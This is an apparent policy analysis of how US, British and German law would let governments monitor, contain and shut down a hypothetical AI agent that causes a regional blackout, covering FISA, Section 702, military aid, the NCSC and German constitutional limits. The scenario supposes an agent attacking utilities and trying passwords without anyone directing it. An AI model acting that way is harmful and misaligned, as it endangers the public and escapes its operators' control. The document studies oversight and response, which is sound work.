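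### An agent with no known operator

An AI agent has no privacy rights of its own, but it uses machines and accounts that belong to people who do. Monitoring it is legally complicated because its traffic is mixed with theirs. Several of the legal routes to monitoring also depend on finding a person or a government behind the agent.

| Route | What the law requires | If nobody directed the agent |
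|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | Permission | Works |
| Computer trespasser | A "person" with no right of access | Arguable |
| Emergency disclosure | Danger of death or serious injury | Works |
| Warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Works while a human culprit is plausible |
| FISA Title I | A foreign power or its agent | Does not work |
| Section 702 of FISA | A foreigner abroad | Arguable |

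The trespasser exception may not apply, because software is not a legal person. The government could reply that the agent's user is the trespasser, even if the user did not intend the break-in, or that intercepting messages no person sent harms nobody's privacy. Both replies seem reasonable, but the government could avoid the argument by getting the electricity company's consent.

A warrant can become harder to justify as investigators learn more. On the first morning, a criminal may well be responsible, so the FBI can seek the agent's logs as evidence of computer crime. If those logs suggest that no one asked for an attack, a judge might ask what crime the next warrant is meant to investigate. The FBI might cite possible reckless conduct by the user or the developer, but it would be wise to request all the data it needs about the agent in the first application.

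A FISA application must give the target's identity only "if known" and can otherwise describe the target, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government must still show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Courts have refused to attach a percentage to probable cause, but in the earlier invented example, a judge might accept the 50% estimate of a state attack that followed the network trace and would be very unlikely to accept the 13% estimate that followed the developer's logs. An emergency order approved in the first hours could therefore lose its justification before the seven days were over.

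Congress loosened the requirement in 2004 by letting the government treat a foreign terrorist acting alone as an agent of a foreign power. That provision, which applied only to people, expired in 2020. A similar amendment for AI systems would be risky, because an order targeting an AI system could cover every computer the system might enter. Responders also seem unlikely to need one, since consent, emergency disclosure and ordinary warrants already give them access to most of the data in the power-company case.

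### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of FISA let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Instead, a court approved the general procedures once a year. The target had to be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believed to be abroad, and the purpose had to be foreign intelligence. Agencies collected messages from the cables that carry internet traffic ("upstream" collection) and from companies such as Google ("downstream" collection).

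Section 702 targets did not have to be agents of a foreign power, which made the law more flexible than Title I in an AI emergency. If the NSA cannot confirm the nationality of a target who seems to be abroad, it presumes the target is foreign, as *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains. The NSA could therefore start monitoring whoever was using an account on the rival state's servers and stop if the user turned out to be American. An AI agent with no user is a harder case. Each yearly approval also covers only certain categories of foreign intelligence, and an accident might not fit any of them.

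In 2024 Congress expanded the range of companies that must help with intelligence surveillance to include many businesses with access to communications equipment. Data centres were reportedly the main reason. The change could matter a good deal in an AI emergency, because an AI agent may move between data centres whose owners do not provide email or messaging services.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had approved a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Some Republicans wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. Many Democrats objected to Trump's appointment of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence.

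Collection has continued anyway because the court approved another year of surveillance in March, and the law keeps existing orders in effect until they expire. The orders run out on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Roll Call noted in July that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. A company could challenge it, but the government would probably win. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2008 ruling in which the surveillance court enforced orders left over from an earlier expired law.

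Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Jim Himes, who supports renewal, expects the next Congress to insist on much bigger changes. No renewal appears to have passed by early December.

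If Congress does nothing, then after March agencies will need a Title I order for each target. Section 702 had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 (Patel 2026, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*). The government could not write that many applications, so it would lose most of the targets or try to reach them from outside the country. In an AI emergency, it could no longer quickly follow an agent through foreigners' accounts at American cloud companies unless the companies volunteered the data.

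### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers what companies do voluntarily. It lets a company monitor its own systems for security threats despite the Wiretap Act, and monitor someone else's with written consent. It also protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, once they have removed personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Sharing the commands the agent sent to the utility would probably be protected, but sharing a customer's full conversations with the model would go well beyond what the Act protects.

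In early December, the cybersecurity information-sharing law was in force under a temporary measure that was due to expire on the 11th (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law had already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). Infrastructure companies want Congress to renew it for another ten years and cite AI threats as the reason (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

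A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who runs an association of companies that share threat data, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while short extensions kept the law in force, but he thought the uncertainty might discourage new participants. He also wanted Congress to add definitions for AI threats.

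A lapse would therefore probably slow the response to a blackout without stopping it. Companies that already share data would keep doing so, and the Wiretap Act separately lets communications providers do some monitoring to protect their own property. The companies most likely to hesitate are those that have never shared data, which could easily include a regional utility.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

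Critics of surveillance worry that agencies keep emergency access long after they need it. The best evidence is the programme President Bush secretly authorised in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks. It allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk, along with some international calls and emails. The first authorisation lasted about 30 days, but Bush renewed the programme roughly every 45 days, and its parts later moved under court orders. The bulk collection of phone records ended only in November 2015, 14 years after it began.

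The public learned the scale of NSA surveillance in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then studied the NSA's phone programme. Analysts could start from one suspicious number and trace its contacts three steps out. If each phone had contacted 75 others, one search would cover about 420,000 numbers (75³). The NSA searched from about 300 numbers in 2012, which could have brought in more than 120 million numbers. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

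Snowden also revealed PRISM, the NSA's name for downstream collection. In 2011, the surveillance court found that upstream collection was picking up as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year, and ruled that the NSA's handling of such material violated the Constitution. The NSA then changed its methods. The court caught the problem, but only about three years after it first approved the collection, and it relied on the NSA to explain how the system worked.

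Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress created the computer-trespasser exception six weeks after the 2001 attacks and set most of it to expire in 2005, then made it permanent. But other powers from that period expired in 2020, and Section 702's expiry date has given Congress repeated chances to amend that section.

### Documented misuse of Section 702

When the NSA collects foreigners' messages, it also collects the messages Americans exchange with them. The FBI can search part of this data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. They included searches for people arrested during protests over the police killing of George Floyd and a search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

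In 2021 the FBI used about 1.9 million search terms to look for possible victims of foreign hackers who were trying to get into critical infrastructure. The aim was reasonable, since victims can't respond to an attack they don't know about. But the case shows how quickly an infrastructure threat can lead to searches involving a huge number of people. Officials would have an even stronger reason to run such a search if an AI agent were trying passwords at every utility in the country.

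Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*. The FBI's official count of searches for Americans fell to about 5,500 that year. Supporters and critics disagree about how much the drop proves. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that FBI staff had used a filter to find Americans' messages without counting each use as a search.

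Senator Ron Wyden has since warned of "major compliance problems" with Section 702, in a statement cited in EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). In April the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the court's March order within 15 days, but the Congressional Research Service found that it had not done so by 22 June. Outside oversight has also weakened. The Trump administration dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, which left too few members to issue reports as a board.

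### Searching bulk data with AI

AI could make a stored collection of messages far more revealing without adding anything to it. An ordinary search finds messages that contain a particular word or address. A system built on a language model first converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the analyst's question the same way and returns the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

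The rules for searching Section 702 data mostly depend on what an analyst types. A search using an American's name triggers extra restrictions and leaves a record. Patel points out that an analyst could ask a language model who is organising a protest and get an American's name without having typed it. After the blackout, an analyst might ask who had discussed weaknesses in substations and get the names of the engineers who maintain the substations.

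Patel thinks AI weakens two other safeguards. Agencies replace most Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1", but a model may work out the name from the other details. Agencies must also delete some unreviewed data after five years. If a model has reviewed everything and marked much of it as potentially useful, agencies will have to delete far less.

The surveillance court has been more permissive. In 2023 it let the NSA treat automatic sorting and labelling as "processing", which is not a search as long as nobody sees or uses the results. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that analyses data on arrival but returns nothing until an analyst submits a proper search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* supports this approach, arguing that what matters is whether a system makes private information visible to someone.

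That line is sensible for sorting, but it does not address Patel's example, in which a person asks a permissible question and the model returns an American's name. Agencies could reduce the problem by recording whose information each search returns as well as what the analyst typed.

False alarms are another reason to keep such searches narrow. Suppose a developer handles 500 million conversations in the week before the blackout, and a model searching them for plans to attack a power grid wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would flag 50,000 innocent conversations, many of them from engineers, students and novelists. If the FBI received them all, it would spend the first days of its investigation on people who had done nothing wrong. The developer should start with the logs of the account that ran the agent and look further only if it finds a reason there.

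### The government's reply

The government defends Section 702 mainly on the grounds that it is effective. Officials told NPR that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The FBI has said that searches for Americans helped it identify ransomware gangs attacking critical infrastructure, according to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The oversight board also concluded that the programme was highly valuable, but recommended changes.

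Critics reply that the value comes mostly from watching foreigners, and that agencies have not shown they need to search the collected data for Americans without a warrant. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a warrant requirement for these searches would not restrict the collection itself. The requirement could also include an exception for emergencies or for victims who consent.

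Courts have mostly supported the government. Four federal appeals courts have found it reasonable to collect Americans' messages while targeting foreigners. They have said less about searching those messages later. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, said each search must be reasonable in its own right. A trial judge in the same case later ruled that some of the FBI's searches had needed a warrant. The surveillance court disagrees, because it thinks the rules as a whole protect Americans well enough.

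The administration can cite NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security. It bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026). The ban gives an official who is worried about an improper order a clear reason to refuse it. But such surveillance was already illegal, and the critics' examples mostly involve data that agencies can legally hold, including information about Americans bought from commercial brokers. AI makes this information easier to analyse, as Just Security warned in July.

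In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, some former officials who consider Section 702 indispensable also want Congress to ask how AI changes it. Patel wants agencies to show that their limits on keeping data, revealing names and running searches still work when a language model does the searching. She wants that requirement in a statute because a president can easily withdraw a policy; the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security lasted less than two years.

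## Military aid and the National Cyber Security Centre in the United Kingdom

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency. Britain therefore already relies on an intelligence agency to protect domestic networks, while American critics worry that an emergency would let such agencies into them. The British armed forces have a smaller role at home and usually take part only when a civilian body asks.

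### Requesting military help

The procedure for asking is military aid to the civil authorities. The rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publication 02, UK Operations* (2022), which says that civil authorities lead and the armed forces support them. The text dates from 2021 and names some departments that no longer exist, but the current government page on the subject, *Headquarters Standing Joint Command United Kingdom*, still follows it. The doctrine sets these conditions:

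- there is a definite need to act, and the troops' tasks are clear;
- the requester has ruled out help from neighbouring authorities, commercial firms and charities; and
- the requester either lacks the capability and could not reasonably develop it, or cannot deploy enough of it in time.

Defence ministers can waive the conditions in a catastrophe. In the power-company case, a request for generators and fuel lorries would probably meet the conditions on the first night, but a request for cyber specialists might not, because many British firms investigate intrusions and the doctrine forbids using troops as a cheaper alternative to commercial firms.

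The electricity company could not request military aid directly. In a major emergency, the police, councils, health service and utilities form a strategic coordinating group, and a military liaison officer advises it on what to ask for. The request goes to the government department responsible for the problem, whose minister must endorse it and accept the cost. A defence minister then decides whether to approve it. When a hospital needs aid, both health and defence ministers must normally agree, according to NHS England's *Guidance for the NHS in England on requesting military aid*. In Northern Ireland, where soldiers on the streets are a sensitive subject, police requests also pass through the Northern Ireland Office, according to guidance from the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI, 2025).

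Ministers can shorten this process by meeting in COBR, the government's crisis committee. If a defence minister attends and agrees to the request, the other department's minister does not have to make a separate request, though officials still put the details in writing.

A standing order from 1983 lets a local commander act without asking permission when lives are at risk, or to relieve distress or protect significant property. The doctrine sets no minimum rank for a local commander, so a private can decide if no one more senior is on the scene.

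The ministry does not charge for help to save lives. For other emergency work, it charges its extra costs, such as fuel and travel. It usually charges the full cost, including basic pay, once the response turns into recovery. In the power-company case, the first night's generators might cost the energy department nothing, but a team still rebuilding servers a month later would be expensive, so the department would have a good reason to send the troops home.

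### Three legal bases

A British deployment can rest on any of three laws, depending on the work.

| Legal basis | What it covers | Example in the power-company case |
|---|---|---|
| Royal prerogative | Military work that adds to what civilians can do | Military cyber specialists advising the utility |
| Emergency Powers Act 1964 | Civilian work that is urgent and of national importance | Soldiers driving fuel to hospitals |
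| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Whatever temporary emergency regulations allow | Soldiers carrying out tasks that no existing law permits |

The royal prerogative is a set of old powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without an Act of Parliament. No legal test defines "military" work, so officials go by precedent and by whether the task matches the troops' normal duties. For civilian work under the 1964 Act, two members of the Defence Council, which the defence secretary chairs, must sign an order on the same day.

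The 2004 Act is the most powerful of the three because emergency regulations made under it can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. *The Amber Book*, the government's crisis guidance, calls them a last resort for when existing law is not enough. They lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. No government appears to have used them yet.

The Act's definition of an emergency suits an AI incident well. It includes an event that "threatens serious damage to human welfare", as quoted by Forces News, and the Act counts disruption of energy supplies as such damage. A regional blackout caused by an AI agent could therefore qualify whether a foreign state, a criminal or nobody had directed the agent. The American Insurrection Act is much harder to apply to software because it deals with rebellions and conspiracies.

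### Soldiers without police powers

The Ministry of Defence's doctrine says service personnel have only the powers of arrest that ordinary citizens have. In England and Wales, a citizen can arrest someone for a serious offence only if the arrest is necessary, for example to prevent injury or escape, and a police officer cannot reasonably make it. A soldier helping at the electricity company could perhaps hold a saboteur until the police arrived, but could not search a suspect's flat or seize the cloud provider's servers. In Northern Ireland, however, a 2007 Act gives soldiers on duty limited powers to stop, question and arrest people.

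Britain has no equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act, so using troops to help enforce the law is not in itself a crime. Parliament and the ordinary law limit their use instead. Since 1689 the Crown has needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime, and Parliament has to renew the law on military discipline at least every five years. Defence ministers answer to Parliament for each deployment, and soldiers who break the ordinary law can face prosecution.

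These rules give ministers broad discretion. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, almost 1,000 soldiers took over guard duty at places such as Parliament and nuclear sites so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. A similar deployment in the United States might well have faced a legal challenge.

Ministers can also use the procedure for less obvious work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked for military staff to help its Counter-Disinformation Cell, which tracked false information online. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later published the form, DCMS's *Request for Military Aid to the Civil Authorities* (2023). The group accused an army unit of monitoring British citizens' posts, and the government replied that the work looked at trends, not individuals. Reading public posts is not police work in the usual sense,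 so even a British equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act might not have prevented it.

### Why the NCSC is part of GCHQ

Before 2016, a hacked company in Britain could call several public bodies, and it was not obvious which one to choose. The government set up the NCSC in October 2016 by merging GCHQ's information-security arm with a Cabinet Office response team and cyber staff from other organisations. It put the new centre inside GCHQ because most of the government's technical experts, and the secret intelligence on foreign hackers, were already there. It gave the centre an office in central London and a public website to make it approachable.

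The NCSC gives advice and coordinates. It is not a regulator or a police force, and it normally needs a company's consent to work on its network. It has also promised to ask victims before sharing what they tell it with the data-protection regulator, which should reassure company lawyers.

The National Cyber Force, which the government announced in 2020, is responsible for offensive cyber operations. It combines staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the ministry's science laboratory. Its operations disrupt the networks of terrorists, criminals and hostile states, mostly abroad. In 2023 it said it often aims to affect how opponents think, for instance by making them distrust their own information. That would work better on a criminal gang than on an AI agent that nobody is directing, although the force might still be able to disable the servers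 running the agent.

The UK does not fully separate cyber defence from offence, since GCHQ is the NCSC's parent and a partner in the National Cyber Force. But the NCSC and the Force have separate heads, and the NCSC does not answer to a military officer, whereas in the United States one general runs both the NSA and Cyber Command.

The armed forces have also been reorganising their cyber work. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead the defence of military networks and coordinate with the National Cyber Force. The review did not give the military responsibility for civilian networks.

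### Who leads a major incident

The NCSC and the police have used a six-category scale for cyber incidents since 2018. In the top category, a national cyber emergency, ministers give strategic direction through COBR, the NCSC coordinates the response across government, and the police investigate. The NCSC typically leads the response to incidents in the second category. The National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime, handles most major investigations, and the department responsible for the affected industry manages the wider consequences.

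Attributing an AI emergency to a foreign state could change which department leads the response in Britain, though not under the written American rules. According to its doctrine, the Ministry of Defence leads against an "external military threat" and supports other departments in domestic emergencies. But the same document lists the Foreign Office as responsible for cyber defence, probably because the foreign secretary is the minister responsible for GCHQ. If a rival state's army deployed an AI agent that caused a blackout, both departments could claim the lead, and the prime minister would have to choose between them.

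### WannaCry and Jaguar Land Rover

The WannaCry malware reached British hospitals on 12 May 2017, when the NCSC was seven months old. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the malware disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the total cost at £92 million.

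Nobody had rehearsed the response to a national cyberattack on the health service, and the auditors found that it was not immediately clear who should lead. NHS England took charge after declaring a major incident that afternoon. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency helped, but the spread slowed mainly because Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in Devon, registered a web address that the malware checked before running. He did not need secret intelligence to do this. Hospitals had received warnings in March and April to install the missing fix, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

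Hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks from the start of September 2025. The company led its own recovery, with help from private specialists, the NCSC and the police. The attack cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Much of that cost fell on suppliers that had not been hacked themselves. The government's most visible contribution was to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan so that the company could keep paying its suppliers, which neither the armed forces nor the intelligence agencies could have helped with.

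An attack on essential services could cost far more. The government's budget forecaster estimates that such an attack could temporarily add over £30 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, to public borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). The estimate is for a severe national attack, and a blackout in 400,000 homes would cost much less if power returned within a day or two.

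### Whether the arrangement works

Defenders of the British model say that people who break into networks for a living know best how to protect them, and that a small country cannot support two sets of experts. The NCSC's staff can also see an intercepted message without waiting for another agency to release it. In June 2017, a month after the WannaCry attack, the BBC reported that an investigation led by the NCSC had traced the malware to a North Korean group, which few purely civilian agencies could have done so quickly.

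Critics point to the conflict over software flaws, which GCHQ may want to keep secret and the NCSC wants companies to fix. In 2018, GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The process starts from a preference for disclosure, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that settles hard cases. But the chief executive works for the director of GCHQ, so GCHQ is deciding a question in which it has a strong interest, although an independent commissioner oversees the process. The National Security Council is in charge of the equivalent American process.

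Some evidence suggests that defence can take priority over intelligence gathering. In 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from computer to computer as WannaCry did. The flaw would have been very useful for a spy agency to keep. But one published case cannot show how often GCHQ makes the opposite choice, because the flaws it keeps are secret.

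Secrecy also limits public scrutiny. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ and so does not cover the NCSC, though it did cover the Cabinet Office team that the NCSC absorbed. After a badly handled AI incident, a journalist could request the energy department's emails but not the NCSC's.

Distrust does not seem to have stopped companies from contacting the NCSC. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. The count leaves out any victims that did not contact the NCSC because of its link to GCHQ, and it does not show whether a civilian agency would have heard from more. The arrangement looks well suited to ordinary intrusions by foreign hackers. It is less useful when responders urgently need to know why an AI model behaved as it did, because intercepted messages will not explain that.

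### The AI Security Institute and the plans of 2026

The government body best placed to answer it is the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists. It depends on developers' cooperation. Narayan said the government had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, which suggests that this access is not guaranteed.

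On 12 October 2026, Narayan announced that the government was developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The NCSC, the institute and the digital department are working on them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than those governments are designed to handle. Narayan described this work as first steps, and the government does not appear to have since published a plan or said which of these bodies would lead. A separate AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister on wider AI policy. Britain ran a large national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025 but does not seem to have announced one of that size for AI agents.

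The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would bring large data centres under cyber regulation, require essential services to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and let ministers give orders to regulated companies on national security grounds. It was in the House of Lords in October and does not appear to have become law.

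On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with later regulations setting out the details. The government also promised to limit information sharing abroad to certain European countries and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The breadth is a fair concern, but British officials would struggle to enforce an inspection against a developer with no staff or property in the country.

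Some members of the House of Lords want to give the government emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the reply that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A switch that worked only on British data centres would do little about a copy of a dangerous system running abroad, and switching off a foreign model could also halt work at British companies that depend on it.

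### The power-company case in Britain

If the blackout happened in an English region, the electricity company would start restoring power and would call the NCSC. The police would probably chair the local coordinating group, which would look after people with medical equipment at home. Because hospitals would be on generators, COBR would almost certainly meet the same day. The main national bodies would then divide the work roughly as follows.

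| Body | Main job | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Energy department | Leads for central government | Can give orders to the electricity company |
| NCSC | Coordinates the technical response | None |
| National Crime Agency | Investigates who directed the agent, if anyone did | Can arrest, and can search and seize, usually with a warrant |
| AI Security Institute | Studies the model's behaviour | None |
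| Armed forces | Provide generators, transport and planners | No more than any citizen |

Britain would avoid one delay that arises in the American system. The government's best network specialists work for the NCSC, so the electricity company could get their help without a military request, a test of readiness or a dispute between two commands.

Surveillance law would cause fewer problems as well. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant for GCHQ to access a machine without the owner's consent can describe the equipment by its location or by the activity it is being used for. GCHQ would not have to name a suspect or show that a foreign power was involved. This flexibility would be very useful against an AI agent with no known operator, but it also leaves more to the judgement of the officials who write the warrant. A minister and a senior judge must both approve the warrant, though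 in an urgent case the judge can review it up to three working days later.

Shutting down the rented cloud machines could be harder. Under the Electricity Act 1989, the energy secretary can order an electricity company to act in a civil emergency, but that power does not cover cloud providers. Until the new bill passes, ministers would have to persuade the provider to shut the machines down, which would probably be quickest, or else help the police get a court order or use emergency regulations for the first time.

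The US developer would be the hardest company to deal with, because its logs and engineers are in another country. The NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute would each have reason to contact it, much as three American offices might. If the logs showed that nobody had directed the agent, the crime agency would have less to investigate and ministers would need the institute most. The institute already has testing agreements with the leading developers, so the government could ask them now to extend those agreements to emergencies by naming an engineer to call and promising to preserve the logs.

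## Constitutional limits in Germany, France and Japan

British ministers can use soldiers at home fairly freely if a civilian body requests them. Germany, France and Japan have stricter written rules. Germany and Japan adopted theirs after the Second World War, when both had reason to fear their own armies. In the power-company case, all three countries would have to decide whether the military may act on a private network before anyone knows whether the cause is foreign.

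### When German troops may act at home

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces (the Bundeswehr) to deploy for defence, and otherwise only where its text expressly permits. That rule is in Article 87a, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) reads the exceptions strictly. Articles 35 and 87a together provide four routes that matter in an AI emergency:

- All federal and state authorities must help one another, so the Bundeswehr can lend people and equipment if they do not coerce anyone.
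- After a natural disaster or a "particularly grave accident", a state can ask for troops to support its police.
- If the disaster threatens more than one state, the federal government can send troops itself.
- If the survival or democratic order of the country or a state is in danger, troops can help the police fight organised insurgents who have military weapons.

The rules on grave accidents suit an incident of unknown cause because the court held that an accident can still qualify if someone caused it deliberately. But the event must be catastrophic in scale, and a state does not meet the test merely because its police cannot cope. The accident must also have begun, and catastrophic harm must be present or imminent. A blackout in 400,000 homes might fall short on the first evening but qualify on the third day if hospitals were running out of generator fuel.

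If a foreign state was responsible and the blackout amounted to an armed attack, the Bundeswehr could act under its ordinary defence mission. Declaring a "state of defence" takes a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments.

### The rulings of 2006 and 2012

Germany's main court rulings on using military means at home concern hijacked aircraft. A 2005 law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner that someone was using as a weapon. In February 2006, one of the Constitutional Court's two panels struck down that power. It held that killing innocent passengers violated their human dignity, and that troops helping after a disaster could use only the kinds of equipment available to the police.

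The second panel disagreed about the equipment, so in 2012 all the judges decided the point together. They ruled that the Bundeswehr may use specifically military weapons in a disaster, but only as a last resort. They relied partly on the wording of the Basic Law, which says troops "support the police" both in disasters and against armed insurgents. Lawyers already accepted that fighting insurgents could require military weapons. The ruling on human dignity still stands.

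The judges also held that when a disaster crosses state borders, the whole cabinet must approve the deployment, even in urgent cases. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) accordingly voided a clause that let the defence minister decide alone in such cases. An AI agent could reach utilities in three states before the cabinet meets.

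The Federal Constitutional Court does not count purely technical support as a deployment, such as the air force helping a pilot who has lost his bearings. Support becomes a deployment when troops use force or are used to threaten or intimidate people. By the same logic, Bundeswehr specialists could help an electricity company clean its control systems with its permission, but disabling a third party's server would probably be a deployment. No court has ruled on whether software for breaking into computers counts as a specifically military weapon.

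### Anhalt-Bitterfeld

Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in eastern Germany, received this kind of technical help after a cyberattack in July 2021. The district said hackers had "paralyzed" it, and residents went without services and welfare payments, according to DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021). Officials expected to be offline for a week or more. Their disaster declaration gave the district access to federal aid and stayed in force for nearly seven months.

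The Bundeswehr sent a small team of computer specialists to help rebuild the district's systems, while the police remained responsible for finding the hackers. The team could do its work without anyone establishing who was responsible, and because the district had consented, there was no question of coercion.

A private electricity company would need its state government or a federal agency to ask for help on its behalf, because the duty to help applies between public authorities. It would also have to compete for the Bundeswehr's attention if a physical disaster happened at the same time, as one did in July 2021. Juling's *The German Military Response to National Disasters and Emergencies* examines the army's work after that month's floods in western Germany and the arguments over using troops at home.

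### Police and intelligence services

Germany also separates police from intelligence services, largely because the Nazi secret police, the Gestapo, had combined the two. In 1949 the Western Allies let the new West German government set up a domestic intelligence office on the condition that it had no police powers. Federal law still bars that office from making arrests or ordering the police to make them. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that intelligence services and police may exchange personal data for operational use only in exceptional cases. If the foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted a message naming the agent's user, it would have to meet a legal test before giving the name to the police.

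Germany's interior ministry is responsible for cybersecurity and the Bundeswehr for cyber defence, according to *Der Organisationsbereich Cyber- und Informationsraum* (2021), a background paper from the defence ministry (BMVg). The two sides meet at the National Cyber Defence Centre, which opened in 2011. The paper says the centre is meant to spot incidents early, assess them and agree on recommendations. Agencies can use it to pool evidence about a blackout, but each acts under its own powers.

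That separation between intelligence and police work may be weakening. In August 2026, *Kabinett will Nachrichtendiensten aktive Abwehr erlauben* (Clasmann, 2026) reported a cabinet plan to let the intelligence services take active countermeasures as well as collect information. Disabling a server, for example, is much closer to police work than collecting information is.

### Germany's reforms on drones and cyberattacks

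In November 2025 the cabinet approved an amendment to the Aviation Security Act that would let the Bundeswehr use force against dangerous drones when a state's police need help. An earlier version had lapsed when parliament changed that February. The 2012 ruling made such a law easier to defend, because shooting down a drone can require military weapons but does not kill anyone on board.

Germany has given the new powers over computer networks to civilians. Knauth (2026), in *Aktive Cyberabwehr*, reports that the Bundestag passed a cybersecurity law on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the governing parties. All the opposition groups she mentions voted against it. The Bundesrat then approved the law, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Aktive Cyberabwehr*. He mentions recent attacks on supermarket freezers that forced shops in several European countries to throw away tonnes of thawed food.

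The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the government's draft from June, set out the powers in detail. It let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police:

- forbid someone to operate a computer system that is the source of a danger;
- block, limit or redirect harmful traffic, and order internet companies to block or redirect it; and
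- read, delete or change the data involved in an attack, without the owner's knowledge if necessary.

The BKA could use these powers against a cyberattack if the danger was serious and stopping it required cooperation with foreign or international bodies, if the attack threatened the working of federal bodies, or if it could affect Germany's international standing or defence. In the power-company case, the servers in a rival state might meet the last condition even if nobody knew who had sent the agent. Otherwise, the state police would normally be responsible.

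The draft required police to get a judge's order before secretly entering a "private" system to collect data. A system was private if a person used it as their own and it could reveal a great deal about their life. A rented cloud machine that only ran the agent probably would not count as private. When there was no time to reach a judge, a senior official could approve the search, but the approval lapsed unless a court confirmed it within three days.

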